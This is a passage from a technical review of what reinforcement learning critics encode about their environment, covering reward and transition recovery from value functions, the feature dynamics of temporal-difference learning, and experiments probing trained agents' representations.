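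- **A restriction on the reward.** Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's steps from a learner's, and splits the classifier's score into a reward and a shaping term. Kang finds that the split recovers the reward only if the reward depends on the state alone, the environment is deterministic, the transitions connect the states well enough, and training reaches its exact equilibrium.

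All of these results assume the right transitions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider what happens when a reward learned in one environment is used in another. In the original environment the ambiguity is harmless for soft-optimal agents, because every reward that fits their behaviour ranks all policies in the same order. But in an environment with different transitions, two rewards that fit the same behaviour can be the greatest possible distance apart, even if the transitions differ only slightly and in a single state.

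Suppose an action leads to state A or state B with equal probability, and we add 1,000 to the reward for landing in A and subtract 1,000 for landing in B. The expected reward is unchanged, so neither the behaviour nor the Q-values change. If the probabilities are 51 and 49 per cent in a new environment, the same change raises the action's expected reward by 20. Having a critic doesn't help us distinguish the original reward from the modified one, because Q-values contain only expected rewards. The ambiguity disappears if we know that the reward doesn't depend on the landing state.

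Skalse and Abate prove that the guarantee also fails when the discount factor changes. These results describe the worst case over all the rewards that fit, so a particular recovered reward may still transfer well. Skalse and Abate also show that, under the soft-optimal model, the recovered reward is guaranteed to rank all policies correctly only if the model is wrong about nothing except how random the agent is.

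### Recovering the transitions from a known reward

We can also go in the other direction and use a known reward to infer where each action leads. The simplest case is a deterministic environment, where *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions* (Adamczyk, 2025) rearranges the Bellman equation to V(s′) = (Q(s,a) − r(s,a))/γ. We can calculate the right-hand side, and the next state is the one with that value.

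On the ring with a single goal, this almost works. From a state at distance 2, the action towards the goal leads to a state with a value of 1.56, but there is one such state on each side of the goal. Adamczyk suggests using the fact that an agent moves only a short distance in one step, which rules out the state three steps away. This doesn't help at the goal itself, since both neighbours have a value of 1.56 and are one step away. Adamczyk also suggests using value functions from several tasks, and the values for a goal elsewhere on the ring would distinguish most such pairs.

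The preceding section's extra reward of 0.5 next to the goal also removes the ties, but the two closest values, 1.13 and 1.17, are only 0.04 apart. Adamczyk proves that recovery is certain if the critic's error is below δ/(2/γ + 2), where δ is the smallest gap between two states' values. Here that limit is 0.0095, less than 1 per cent of the value. Raising γ to 0.99 increases the tolerance to about 0.015, but it also raises the values to around 18, so the critic has to be accurate to within a tenth of 1 per cent. In Adamczyk's test on small environments with precise values, the method identified every next state correctly. The experiments with less precise values supported the bound.

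In a stochastic environment we need a probability for every possible next state, and looking up one value can't provide them. Letcher and colleagues treat finding these probabilities as solving a system of linear equations. The agent receives its reward on arrival, so a next state s′ contributes M(s′) = r(s′) + γV(s′), and Q(s,a) is the average of M(s′) weighted by the unknown probabilities. Each reward function, or goal, gives one such equation. On the ring, each state and action has eight unknown probabilities, so one goal leaves many solutions. Different models of the environment can therefore produce the same values for the same reward, which researchers call value equivalence.

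Their method, P-learning, reverses ordinary value learning. Q-learning keeps the environment fixed and adjusts Q until the Bellman equation holds, while P-learning keeps Q fixed and adjusts a model of the environment. In a small environment, the update for each state and action is

P ← P − αMᵀ(MP − Q)

where α is a step size, P is the list of probabilities, M has a row for each goal and a column for each next state, and Q has an entry for each goal. Letcher and colleagues prove that the updates converge to the solution nearest the initial guess. If there are enough different goals the solution is unique. Otherwise, the part of P that the Q-values do not determine stays as it was in the guess.

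One goal is enough for almost all reward functions in a finite deterministic environment, but in a stochastic one the theorem requires as many goals as there are states. If each action can lead to at most N states, N − 1 goals are enough when we know which states those are, and 2N − 1 when we don't. When states are continuous, the goals generally have to cover the relevant part of the state space, although a finite number is sometimes enough in deterministic environments.

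Varying the discount factor or the policy does not generally replace extra goals. Letcher and colleagues construct environments with as few as four states in which the Q-values for one goal do not determine the transitions, even when those values are known for every policy and every discount factor. By contrast, two discount factors are enough to recover a reward from behaviour.

### How well recovery works in trained agents

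Letcher and colleagues tested the theory on three versions of FourRooms, a grid of 68 open cells divided into four rooms. They trained Q-value critics on several goals and extracted a model of the grid from each. They then computed policies for two new tasks using only the model, and ran them in the real grid.

| Version | What an action does | Training goals | Result on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
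| Deterministic | moves one cell in the chosen direction | 1 | optimal |
| Windy | turns 90° off course half the time | 4 | within about 1% of optimal |
| Teleporting | as in the deterministic version, but four cells send the agent to a random cell of the opposite room | 20 | within about 0.1% of optimal |

The first two results match the theory and the third exceeds it, because the theorem for stochastic environments requires 68 goals. The setups for the first two made extraction easier. In the deterministic version, a random amount was subtracted from the reward at every cell, which ensures that no two cells tie. A plain reward at one goal would have left ties. In the windy version, the extraction method was told in advance that an action can lead only to the current cell or its four neighbours, so it had to find 5 unknown probabilities for each action instead of 68.

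The experiments with continuous states went well beyond what the theory covers. In Reacher, an agent controls an arm with two joints and must bring its tip close to a target. Letcher and colleagues trained it on only four targets. The learned Q-values had a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the extracted model had an error of only 0.00012. This can happen because P-learning relies on the Q-values being consistent from one state to the next, and as with reward recovery, a critic can be wrong about the level of its values and still be consistent.

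The small error may also make the method look better than it is, because the extracted model starts from the guess that the next state is almost the same as the current one, which is already a good prediction if the arm moves little in one step. The planning tests are stronger evidence. Policies trained only inside the model were close to optimal on three new tasks, including one that required particular joint speeds, even though the training rewards depended only on the tip's position.

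In MountainCar, Letcher and colleagues trained one agent on four position goals and another on four velocity goals. The models extracted from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. The researchers take this as a sign that agents with very different objectives can encode similar models. This also means the two models share most of their errors, and I expect some of that agreement comes from the network and fitting procedure they shared.

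They also trained Reacher critics with 42 combinations of depth and width, using ten random seeds for each. The rank correlation between an agent's return and the error of its extracted model was −0.98, so better agents almost always gave more accurate models. The Pearson correlation was −0.82. These results come from one task and one training method, with only the size of the network changing.

### Computed from the values or laid out in the features

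P-learning uses only the critic's outputs, not its features. To find where an action leads, it compares that action's Q-values with the values of every other state. The information is spread over the whole value function, and the person running the method has to combine it. If we copied the Q-values for FourRooms into a table, we could extract the same model from the table, even though it has no features.

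P-learning uses only a critic's outputs, so it would return the same model for a critic whose single feature equals V and for one with a detailed map of the environment in its last layer, as long as their outputs agree. A successful extraction shows that the values determine the transitions, but not that the features φ(s) represent which states are next to s, or that the critic uses such information to calculate its predictions. Reward recovery has the same limitation, since r = (I − γP)V depends on Φ only through V.

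Training on many goals does constrain the features somewhat. Suppose a critic on the ring evaluates one fixed policy for a goal at each of the eight states, using shared features and separate readout weights for each goal. Its table of values, with one column per goal, is the successor representation M = (I − γP)⁻¹, from which we can recover the transitions as P = (I − M⁻¹)/γ. M has eight independent columns, so the feature matrix Φ needs at least eight too. But any eight independent columns would do, and they need not vary smoothly around the ring or resemble a map in any other way.

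## What temporal-difference training puts into the features

The TD update rule determines how training changes a critic's features. In 2021, Lyle and Rowland used the rule to argue that TD learning puts information about the environment into a critic even when there is no reward. Their argument starts with a table of values, then adds features and extra value heads, and needs new assumptions at each step.

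### The errors that TD removes last

Suppose the critic is a table with one number per state, the policy is fixed, and training updates every state at once in very small steps. If V_t is the table at time t, TD learning changes it at the rate

dV_t/dt = r + γPV_t − V_t

Since r = V − γPV, the error V_t − V changes at the rate −(I − γP)(V_t − V). P only multiplies a mode by its eigenvalue λ, so the part of the error along that mode shrinks by the factor exp(−(1 − γλ)t). Monte Carlo learning moves each state towards its observed return, which equals V on average, so every part of the error shrinks by exp(−t). On the ring of eight states, with a random walk and γ = 0.9, this much of the starting error remains:

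| Waves around the ring | TD rate, 1 − γλ | TD, t = 2 | TD, t = 5 | Monte Carlo, t = 2 | Monte Carlo, t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (constant) | 0.10 | 82% | 61% | 14% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 0.36 | 48% | 16% | 14% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 1.00 | 14% | 0.7% | 14% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 1.64 | 3.8% | 0.03% | 14% | 0.7% |
| 4 (alternating) | 1.90 | 2.2% | 0.01% | 14% | 0.7% |

TD corrects smooth errors slowly because its targets contain them too. If the critic overestimates a whole region, its prediction for the next state is also too high, so the target barely corrects the error. The neighbours' predictions quickly correct an overestimate at a single state.

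Lyle and Rowland prove that, for almost every starting table, the remaining error ends up pointing along the slowest mode. If k tables start from different random values, their errors come to span the k slowest modes. With no reward, V is zero and the table consists entirely of this fading error, so its shape depends only on P and the starting values. Monte Carlo training instead moves the table in a straight line from its starting values to V, so the error keeps its original shape.

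The trace in a single table is weaker than this suggests. The slowest mode to decay in any transition matrix is the constant one, which is the same in every environment and so has no information about layout. On the small ring, 14 per cent of the constant error is left at t = 20, but only 0.07 per cent of the one-wave error, which distinguishes one side of the ring from the other. The trace is stronger in larger environments. On a ring of 80 states, the one-wave modes shrink at a rate of 0.103, hardly faster than the constant mode, so information about the large-scale layout lasts about as long as the error does.

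The trace also depends on the starting values, because TD produces layout information by starting with random noise in the initial table and removing the fine parts first. If the table starts at zero and the reward is at a single goal, the values on the two sides of the ring stay equal throughout training, so the error never contains anything that distinguishes left from right. "Almost every" excludes this starting point, but a network whose outputs begin close to zero starts near it.

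The proof also needs a correction. Lyle and Rowland rank modes by the absolute value of λ, but the rate also depends on the sign of λ. The alternating mode has λ = −1, so their ranking would place it equal to the constant mode, although the alternating mode is the first to disappear. Their results for several tables hold if we rank the modes by λ itself.

The sign of λ matters less when the targets include several steps of real reward. Lyle and Rowland show that n-step targets leave the modes unchanged and make the rate 1 − (γλ)ⁿ. For n = 2 on the ring, this is 0.19 for both the constant and the alternating mode, because a walker is always back on a square of the same colour after two steps. The slowest errors to shrink are therefore not all smooth. For n = 5, the one-wave rate is 0.90, close to Monte Carlo's 1, so a critic trained on long stretches of real reward should pick up little of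 the environment's structure in this way.

### One value head changes the features in one direction

In a network, the table is the product Φw, and training changes both factors. Let δ = r + γPΦw − Φw be the list of TD errors, one per state. Lyle and Rowland treat Φ as a free table with a row for each state, which gives the updates

dΦ/dt = αδwᵀ

dw/dt = βΦᵀδ

where α and β are the learning rates. The matrix δwᵀ has rank one. Every column of Φ changes by the same pattern over states, δ, multiplied by that column's own readout weight. With w = (2, −1, 0), the first column changes by 2δ, the second by −δ and the third not at all.

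If w stays fixed, we can add up these changes over the whole of training:

Φ_t = Φ₀ + (V_t − V₀)wᵀ/|w|²

Here V_t is the critic's current prediction Φ_t w. When the critic has one frozen readout, training adds only the change in the value function to Φ. By the end, the critic has learned only V, and the rest of Φ is left over from the random initialisation.

If w also trains, its direction can change, and updates made at different times can add different patterns to different columns. Lyle and Rowland found no general result for this case, and they warn that the features need not pick up environment information at all. (When reward is rare, w can shrink towards zero, which stops the features from changing.)

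In the special case where the two learning rates are equal, the matrix ΦᵀΦ − wwᵀ never changes during training, because δ drives both updates. A critic that starts with very small weights therefore always has ΦᵀΦ ≈ wwᵀ, so the columns of Φ are all approximately multiples of a single pattern. Once the predictions are right, that pattern has to be V.

Tang and Munos (2023), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Representation Dynamics under TD-learning*, prove that training Φ along with w helps prediction in reversible environments, where the agent makes each move as often as its opposite in the long run. In these environments, the TD updates are gradient descent on a weighted version of the value error, so the error can only fall. In simulations of 100 random environments that were very likely not reversible, the error still fell overall, though not always steadily. This result concerns the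 product Φw, so it is compatible both with features that form a map and with features that are all copies of V.

### Many heads, one reward

An ensemble critic has many value heads, which all predict the same value function from the same features, each with its own readout w₁, w₂ and so on. The update to Φ is now a sum of rank-one terms, one per head, and together they can move the features in every direction. Lyle and Rowland prove that the features then come to span the smoothest modes of P, under four assumptions:

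- there are far more heads than features
- the readouts stay frozen at their random starting values
- the reward is zero everywhere
- the eigenvalues of P are real and all different in size.

In the proof, the head-by-head update contains the sum of wᵢwᵢᵀ over all heads. With many independent random readouts of suitable size, this sum converges to the identity matrix, so the columns no longer interact. Each column then follows dΦ/dt = −(I − γP)Φ, like a separate table learning by TD with no reward. By the table result, the fine modes decay first, and K columns end up spanning the K slowest modes.

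The last assumption is the mildest. When modes have equal eigenvalues, as the one-wave modes on the ring do, the features still approach the space those modes span, but they don't settle on particular directions within it. If P lacks a full set of eigenvectors, a similar result holds for groups of related vectors called Jordan blocks.

The zero-reward assumption matters much more. With a reward, each column also receives r multiplied by a random number, the sum of its readout weights over all heads. If ε is the list of these numbers, the features follow

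Φ_t = exp(−(I − γP)t)(Φ₀ − Vεᵀ) + Vεᵀ

The first term fades and leaves Vεᵀ, whose columns are all multiples of V. The path reflects the environment's structure, because the first term fades along the smooth modes of P, but the endpoint is specific to the reward. On the ring with a single goal, the two states at distance 2 from the goal end up with identical features, however many columns there are. Any difference between the left and right states was in the fading noise, which is down to 16 per cent by t = 5.

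Lyle and Rowland list the limits for two other kinds of ensemble, whose heads predict the same reward under several discount factors or several policies. In the limit, these ensembles behave like a single task with the average discount factor or the average policy. These limits also contain the true reward, so varying the discount factor or policy does not produce a map of the environment.

Freezing the readouts also prevents the critic in the theorem from learning to predict its reward. At the endpoint, each head's prediction is V multiplied by ε·wᵢ, a random number whose typical size is the square root of the ratio of features to heads. With 10 features and 1,000 heads, a typical head predicts about a tenth of the true value, and some predictions have the wrong sign. We should therefore be cautious about applying the result to critics that do learn to predict their reward.

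If the columns are all multiples of V, they are redundant, but classical convergence proofs for the readout assume that no column is a linear combination of the others. *Finite Sample Analysis of Linear Temporal Difference Learning with Arbitrary Features* (Xie, Chandra and colleagues, 2025) removes this assumption. It proves that linear TD learning on fixed features converges to a set of solutions, even when the features are redundant, and gives the rate. The readout can therefore still be trained, but many different weight vectors solve the problem equally well, so an interpreter should not read much into any one weight.

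The critic's features may be useful before training converges. In Lyle and Rowland's experiment on the 30-state chain, the singular vectors of the successor matrix generally fitted the value functions of later policies better than the smooth eigenvectors of P did. When V was added to both sets, the smooth eigenvectors fitted the next policy's value function better. Shortly before a set of value estimates converges, TD training leaves it with roughly this combination of V and some smooth modes.

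### Many heads, random rewards

The features converge to a different limit when each head predicts the value of its own randomly generated reward, called a random cumulant. The rest of the set-up, including the frozen readouts, stays the same. Lyle and Rowland show that the limit is (I − γP)⁻¹Z, where Z is a matrix of random numbers. Each column of the limit is the value function of a random reward under the current policy. The task's true reward affects the limit only through its influence on the policy, and therefore on P.

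On the ring, a random reward contains all eight modes in equal strength on average, and the value function multiplies each by its gain. At γ = 0.9, the constant mode makes up about 85 per cent of these columns' mean square and the two one-wave modes about 13 per cent. The one-wave modes account for 83 per cent of the variance between states. Two or more such columns would give a rough position on the ring, including which side of the goal a state is on, which the ensemble's columns cannot show.

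Proto-value functions are a sensible choice of features under a random walk when the reward is unknown. Lyle and Rowland prove that, for any policy, the left singular vectors of the successor matrix minimise the expected error if the reward's entries are independent and normally distributed. These vectors are the leading directions of (I − γP)⁻¹Z, and they match the eigenvectors of P when P is symmetric.

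The proof needs infinitely many heads, but far fewer may be enough. Tang and Munos trained two features on random environments with 30 states and measured how much of the smooth modes the features captured, on a scale where the maximum is 1 if P is symmetric. They tried one, two, four and eight random rewards. The score rose faster and finished higher with more rewards, and eight brought it above 0.8. Even a single reward raised the score, so the features captured some transition structure from one task.

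### When the readouts train too

Lyle and Rowland simulated what changes when the readouts are trained, as they are in real critics. They used a random walk without reward on a four-room grid of 105 states, and trained 10 features with 20 heads. With frozen readouts, the features converged to smooth modes, as the theorem predicts. With trainable readouts, a feature soon resembled the smooth mode with the fifth-largest eigenvalue, but later turned into the finest mode, which has the most negative eigenvalue. With only one head, the features mostly stayed at their initial values.

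The late switch to a fine mode is hard to explain. With one feature, the equations would rule it out, because the readouts could only change the speed at which all the modes shrink by the same factor, and the fine modes would always shrink faster. With ten features, the readouts also mix the columns. Lyle and Rowland leave the question open. The simulation covers only one small grid, but it shows that the smooth-mode theorem does not carry over to trained readouts without further work.

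Later theory instead assumes that the readouts learn so fast that w is always the best TD solution for the current Φ. Tang and Munos prove that ΦᵀΦ then stays constant, so the columns of Φ keep their lengths and the angles between them, and cannot all turn into copies of V. If P is symmetric and the rewards are varied enough (formally, if RRᵀ is the identity matrix, where R has one column per reward), the features move steadily towards the smoothest modes. RRᵀ can equal the identity only if there are at least as many rewards as states. With one reward, the features aren't guaranteed to move this way even if P is symmetric, since the reward can pull them away from the transition structure.

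The assumption of fast readouts does not describe ordinary practice well. When Tang and Munos raised the learning rate of the heads in a DQN agent, performance usually got worse, apparently because the heads then did most of the fitting and left the shared layers little to learn from.

*Bootstrapped Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Le Lan, Tu and colleagues, 2023) makes the same assumption and compares TD with Monte Carlo training. Monte Carlo training produces the top left singular vectors of (I − γP)⁻¹G, where G has one column for each reward that the heads predict. These vectors are the directions that capture most of the variation in the value functions. If G is the identity matrix, so that every state has its own reward, and training weights all states equally, TD can settle only on invariant subspaces of P, which are sets of features whose expected values one step later are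 weighted sums of the same features.

Suppose that the features include a mode with eigenvalue λⱼ but leave out a smoother one with eigenvalue λᵢ. Le Lan and colleagues show that when they add a tiny amount of the missing mode to the features, TD training makes it grow, by an amount that depends on γ(λᵢ − λⱼ). Only the smoothest set of modes is stable. The proof requires real eigenvalues, and it does not show that training must reach this set. In simulations with 30 random matrices of 50 states and three features, TD training did reach the smoothest invariant subspace, and Monte Carlo training reached the singular vectors.

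Monte Carlo training can therefore produce a map of the environment, depending on what the critic predicts. The earlier result applies to a critic that predicts one reward, where training leaves no trace of the environment along its path and ends at V. If the critic predicts a separate reward for every state, its targets make up the whole successor matrix, and any compact summary of that matrix describes the environment.

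Setting G = r applies Le Lan and colleagues' condition to the ordinary case of a single reward. TD training then stops either when every feature is uncorrelated with the reward or when V is a weighted sum of the features. With a single goal, the first case means that every feature is zero at the goal, so the readout has nothing to learn. In the second case, the condition does not constrain the other feature columns. Their contents depend on the initialisation and the path training took, so two runs on the same task could end with quite different values in those columns.

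TD and Monte Carlo features agree when P is symmetric and the rewards are varied, as for a random walk on the ring. They differ when the agent prefers some places to others. Suppose an agent leaves state A for state B half the time, and leaves B for A a quarter of the time, with γ = 0.9. If the critic has a single feature, TD gives it the same value in both states, because the slowest-decaying mode of P is constant. Monte Carlo training gives it 0.68 in A and 0.73 in B, where the agent spends more time. In a small four-state room, Le Lan and colleagues increased this kind of asymmetry by making the policy progressively greedier. The TD features then gave more accurate TD value estimates than the Monte Carlo features.

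TD features may never settle if the agent keeps cycling through the same states. Le Lan and colleagues give an example in which the agent repeatedly visits three states in a fixed order. Two of the three eigenvalues of the transition matrix P are complex, and no pair of real features that includes the constant mode is closed under P. A critic with two features therefore keeps rotating through different pairs throughout training. All these pairs are equally good for learning the value function afterwards, so an interpreter who examined the critic at two different times could find different but equally useful features.

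### Networks in place of tables

All these results treat Φ as a table whose rows change independently, but in a neural network an update for one state also changes the features of others. In very wide networks with a certain scaling, the features stay close to their random initial values, and training does little more than adjust a linear model on top of them. *Can Temporal-Difference and Q-Learning Learn Representation* (2020) analyses very wide two-layer networks with a different scaling, in which the features do move. It proves that TD learning then reaches the minimum of the projected Bellman error, the part of the Bellman error that the features can express. The theorem does not describe the features that TD learning produces.

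Early training can also have lasting effects on a network that it would not have on a table. The doctoral thesis *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (Lyle, 2022) reports that deep reinforcement learning agents are prone to memorise, and attributes this to the unstructured form of their early prediction targets. The table model predicts that early features lean towards the smooth modes, so the thesis is a reason to doubt that the model describes the early training of large agents.

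*On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) gives the theory closest to a real critic. It analyses two-layer networks of finite width, with all weights trained together and one gradient step for each new set of targets. It drops the assumptions of frozen readouts, fast readouts and infinitely many heads, but its theorems cover only a family of environments that Li and colleagues constructed.

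In these environments, an episode has a fixed number of stages, and at each stage the agent sees a point x on a sphere in d dimensions. The rewards and transitions depend on x only through certain quadratic functions that the agent is not told. After a single update with an informative target, the hidden features line up better with the quadratic part of r + Pv, where v is the critic's current estimate for the next stage. Li and colleagues found that training all the weights gave a response to the quadratic signal 2(d + 1) times as large as updating the readout alone, or 22 times for d = 10.

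A second version of the setting has two actions and a reward only at the last stage. The critic for the last stage learns first, and each critic's predictions then become the targets for the stage before it. An earlier stage can start learning useful features while the later critic is still inaccurate, because a rough estimate that is correlated with the right quadratic function is enough. The error falls exponentially with the number of updates, except for error from sampling and finite width and a shift in value that is the same for both actions.

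Q-learning can learn about the observations at stages before the last only because its target takes the maximum over the two actions at the next stage, which makes some observations worth more than others. Under the random policy that collects the data, the expected return from any of those stages is 1/2 whatever the agent sees or does, so a critic that evaluated this policy would have nothing to learn about the observations there.

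In this construction, up to d(d + 1)/2 − 1 quadratic functions (54 for d = 10) can influence where the agent goes next at each stage, but the optimal Q-values depend on only one of them. Apart from errors in the critic's estimates, the targets contain only that function, so TD learning does not push the features to represent the others. The transitions determine which function of the current observation predicts later reward, but the reward selects it from all the functions that govern the dynamics. Each stage has its own network, so the theory does not cover what happens when one set of features has to serve states at different distances from the reward, as in most critics.

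## What trained critics have been found to encode

In theory, a critic trained on one reward could learn smooth modes of the environment, several copies of V, or a mixture. The assumptions behind each prediction fail in real networks, so we need measurements. Researchers have estimated how much information a trained network's features hold about a chosen quantity and checked which states have similar features. They have also studied critics trained on many different goals, which should represent more of the environment's structure.

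### Four information measures

Garcin and colleagues trained agents on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels. Each agent trained on 200 levels of one game and saw only the screen. They compared PPO agents whose actor and critic shared a network with PPO agents whose actor and critic had separate networks.

After training, they estimated the mutual information between the features and several other quantities. Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces our uncertainty about another. Let Z be the features at one step and Z′ the features at the next step of the same episode. The four measures are:

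- I(Z;L), the information about which training level the agent is in. A network with a high value can memorise individual levels.
- I(Z;V), the information about the discounted reward that the agent went on to collect before the episode ended.
- I(Z;Z′), the information that the features at one step give about those at the next. It is high if we can easily tell a consecutive pair from two unrelated steps.
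- I((Z,Z′);A), the information that the two sets of features together give about the action the agent took between them.

For PPO, separating the networks changed these measures as follows, relative to a shared network:

| Information about | Separate actor | Separate critic |
|---|---|---|
| Training level, I(Z;L) | −20% | +35% |
| Value, I(Z;V) | +37% | +41% |
| Next features, I(Z;Z′) | −96% | +324% |
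| Action taken, I((Z,Z′);A) | +23% | −48% |

The actor and the critic changed in opposite directions on every measure except value. Garcin and colleagues found the same kind of difference between actor and critic in two algorithms related to PPO.

The loss of action information is evidence against the critic having a detailed map of the game. If its features gave every state its own place, we could usually work out from two consecutive steps which way the agent had moved. The separate critic had less than half as much of this information as the separate actor (0.52 against 1.23 times the shared network's figure). Garcin and colleagues prove that if features match the true states on both I(Z;Z′) and I((Z,Z′);A), then the current features and action are enough to predict the next features. The separate critic gained on the first measure and lost on the second, so training on value alone did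 not push it towards a self-contained model of the game.

### How a value function can pass for a map

Because of the Bellman equation, value changes gradually along a trajectory, so even a critic whose features contained only V would have a high I(Z;Z′). The 324 per cent increase therefore does not show by itself that the critic represents which states follow which.

On the ring of eight states, with one goal and an agent that steps either way at random, I(Z;Z′) is highest when the features identify each state exactly. The next state could be any of eight, which is 3 bits of uncertainty. Knowing the current state narrows this to two possibilities, or 1 bit, so I(Z;Z′) is 2 bits. If the only feature is V, which has five distinct values on the ring, the uncertainty about the next value is 2.25 bits, and knowing the current value reduces it to 0.75 bits on average. I(Z;Z′) is then 1.5 bits,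 three quarters of the maximum.

The action measure fully separates the two cases. Exact positions reveal whether the agent stepped clockwise or anticlockwise, which is 1 bit of information. Two consecutive values show whether the agent moved towards or away from the goal, but not which side of the goal it was on, so they give no information about the action. A critic whose features were mostly V would therefore score well on value and on consecutive features but badly on actions, which is roughly the pattern in Procgen.

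The large percentage also depends on the comparison with a shared network. That network's features had to serve the actor too, and the actor's own features hold almost no information about the next step, so the baseline figure was probably low.

Level identity may also account for some of the increase. An agent stays in the same level for a whole episode, so features that only identified the level would still predict the next step's features. With 200 equally common levels, the features at consecutive steps would share log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits, without encoding anything about any level's layout.

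The increase in value information probably comes mostly from the data. Changing PPO's critic changes the policy, and so the images the agent sees. The images seen by agents with separate networks themselves contained more information about value. The shared features captured about 89 per cent of the value information in their images, and the separate critic's features about 94 per cent. That difference is too small to produce a 41 per cent rise. The comparison is rough, because the estimator sometimes underestimates how much value information the images contain.

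The separate critic made nine passes over each batch of data and the shared network made three, which could explain some of the additional level information. In another algorithm that Garcin and colleagues tested, the actor's level information rose mainly because of additional training updates.

### A maze with known equivalences

Information measures show how much a representation encodes but not how that content is arranged. Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) studied the arrangement directly in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, using a maze where they could work out which states are equivalent.

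Their notion of equivalence is easiest to see in a grid of two cells by two, with the goal in the top right corner. Reflecting the grid across the diagonal through the goal swaps the top left and bottom right cells. If we also swap "up" with "right" and "down" with "left", every transition and every reward stays the same. The two swapped cells pose the same problem facing in different directions, so we can solve the task as if the grid had three states. In general, a symmetry g relabels states and actions so that

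P(s,a,s′) = P(g(s),g(a),g(s′)) and r(s,a) = r(g(s),g(a))

where P(s,a,s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. States that g maps onto one another are equivalent, and the smaller problem that results from merging them is a homomorphic image of the original.

The maze copies a labyrinth that neuroscientists used to study navigation in mice. To reach the goal, the agent must choose between two branches six times. It receives a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing elsewhere. It sees the maze from above as an image. Halvagal and colleagues trained a DQN agent and a PPO agent, with identical networks up to the output layers, until both solved the maze. In the PPO agent, the actor and critic shared their features.

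They then recorded the features at every state, subtracted the average over all states, and calculated the cosine similarity between the features of each pair of states. This is 1 if the two feature vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. They averaged the similarity over pairs of equivalent states, over pairs with the same best action, and over all pairs.

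In the DQN agent, equivalent states had similar features, while states that shared only a best action were not much more similar than other states. PPO showed the reverse. Its value predictions were also less accurate than DQN's, which suggests that the actor's training signal dominated the shared layers. A separate PPO critic might have learned quite different features, since the separate critics in Procgen lost action information.

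The overlap between equivalent pairs of states and pairs that share a best action cannot explain why PPO's features are grouped by action. Of all pairs of states, 2.4 per cent are equivalent and 30 per cent share a best action. Of the equivalent pairs, 62 per cent share a best action, so features that group equivalent states will also make same-action pairs look slightly similar. This effect is small because only 5 per cent of the same-action pairs are equivalent.

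DQN cannot give all equivalent states identical features, because the agent solved the maze and 38 per cent of equivalent pairs need different actions. If two states had identical features, the readout would give them the same Q-values and therefore the same best action. A value-based agent with several actions has to retain information such as which direction to move in, which a critic that predicts only V(s) does not need.

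DQN and PPO differ in their training data as well as in what they predict. DQN learns from a store of old experience, while PPO learns only from what its current policy has just done. As a control, Halvagal and colleagues trained a third agent with SARSA(n), which predicts Q-values as DQN does but learns from fresh experience as PPO does. Like DQN's features, its features grouped equivalent states, so what the network learns to predict seems to matter more than where the data come from.

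The control was an imperfect match. It used a smaller maze with four choices, and although DQN and PPO were retrained on that maze, SARSA(n) also needed potential-based shaping, with the potential based on each state's distance to the goal. Equivalent states are equally far from the goal, so their shaped rewards also matched, which may have helped SARSA(n) group them.

The evidence was weaker outside the maze. Nobody has an exact list of equivalent states for Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, or for the video game Pong, so Halvagal and colleagues used mirror images, reflecting Cartpole left to right and Pong top to bottom. In Cartpole, only DQN gave mirrored states more similar features than random pairs, but both DQN and PPO grouped states by action. In Pong, DQN's mirrored states were only slightly more similar than the baseline, and PPO grouped states by action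 mainly in its last layers.

Mirror images are a small part of the equivalences in these games, and flipping a Pong frame can produce a picture unlike any the agent has seen. A further problem in Cartpole is that the agent earns the same reward at every step until the pole falls. A good agent's value is therefore nearly the same in most states, so the value signal does little to determine which states the features group together.

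### What the grouping rules out

In a diffusion map, distant states have dissimilar features even if they have the same value. On the ring, for example, the two states two steps from the goal have the same value but are four steps apart, the maximum distance.

The cosine similarity of this pair is −1 if the features are the two one-wave modes, −0.75 if they are the rows of the successor representation for a random walk at γ = 0.9 after subtracting the average, and 1 if the only feature is V. A critic that gives such a pair nearly the same features cannot be a pure diffusion map, because the transitions keep the two states apart.

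The maze result is less clear-cut. In a branching maze, two states are equivalent only if they are in the same side branch off the route to the goal and at the same depth within it. A random walk takes a long time to leave a side branch, so even a diffusion map would make these states somewhat similar.

A smaller maze shows how large this effect could be. Suppose three successive two-way choices lead from a start to eight ends, one of which is the goal, for 15 states in total. The agent tries each of three directions with equal probability and stays put if there is no passage. If the features are the three smoothest modes apart from the constant one, equivalent pairs have an average cosine similarity of 0.14, compared with −0.08 over all pairs. I left out the start because it is zero in all three modes. A pure map would therefore pass a test that only checks whether equivalent states are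 more alike than average.

Similarities also vary widely around the average. In this map, two neighbouring ends of a side branch have a similarity of 1, while two ends in opposite halves of the largest side branch have a similarity of −0.41. A critic that grouped states by their relation to the goal would make both pairs similar. Halvagal and colleagues found high similarity for DQN, which is hard to get from a map, but they did not report it separately for near and distant equivalent states. They found that similarity increased with depth in the maze. The small map has the same trend, with an average of −0.22 for equivalent states at the second choice and 0.20 at the ends, so the trend does not favour either explanation.

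Even a clear result for distant equivalent states would not show whether the features are organised around value or around the merged version of the maze, because equivalent states in this maze are the ones with equal value. The merged maze still contains transitions, with actions that lead between a smaller set of places. Distinguishing these possibilities requires states that have the same value but different surroundings, such as a dead end and a junction that are both five steps from the goal.

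### Critics trained to reach every state

A critic trained on one reward can merge states that have the same value. This no longer works if the reward is for reaching a goal state that keeps changing. Two states that are equally far from one goal are usually at different distances from another, so a critic that predicts values for every goal has to distinguish them. Under one fixed policy, these values form the successor representation, from which we can recover the transitions.

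Contrastive reinforcement learning trains such a critic without a reward signal from the environment. The critic has two networks, one that turns a state and action into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and one that does the same for a goal. Its prediction is high when the two embeddings are close together. Training moves the embedding of a state and action from a recorded trajectory closer to the embedding of a state the agent reached later in that trajectory, and away from the embeddings of states from other trajectories. Unlike TD learning, this method never uses the critic's own predictions as targets.

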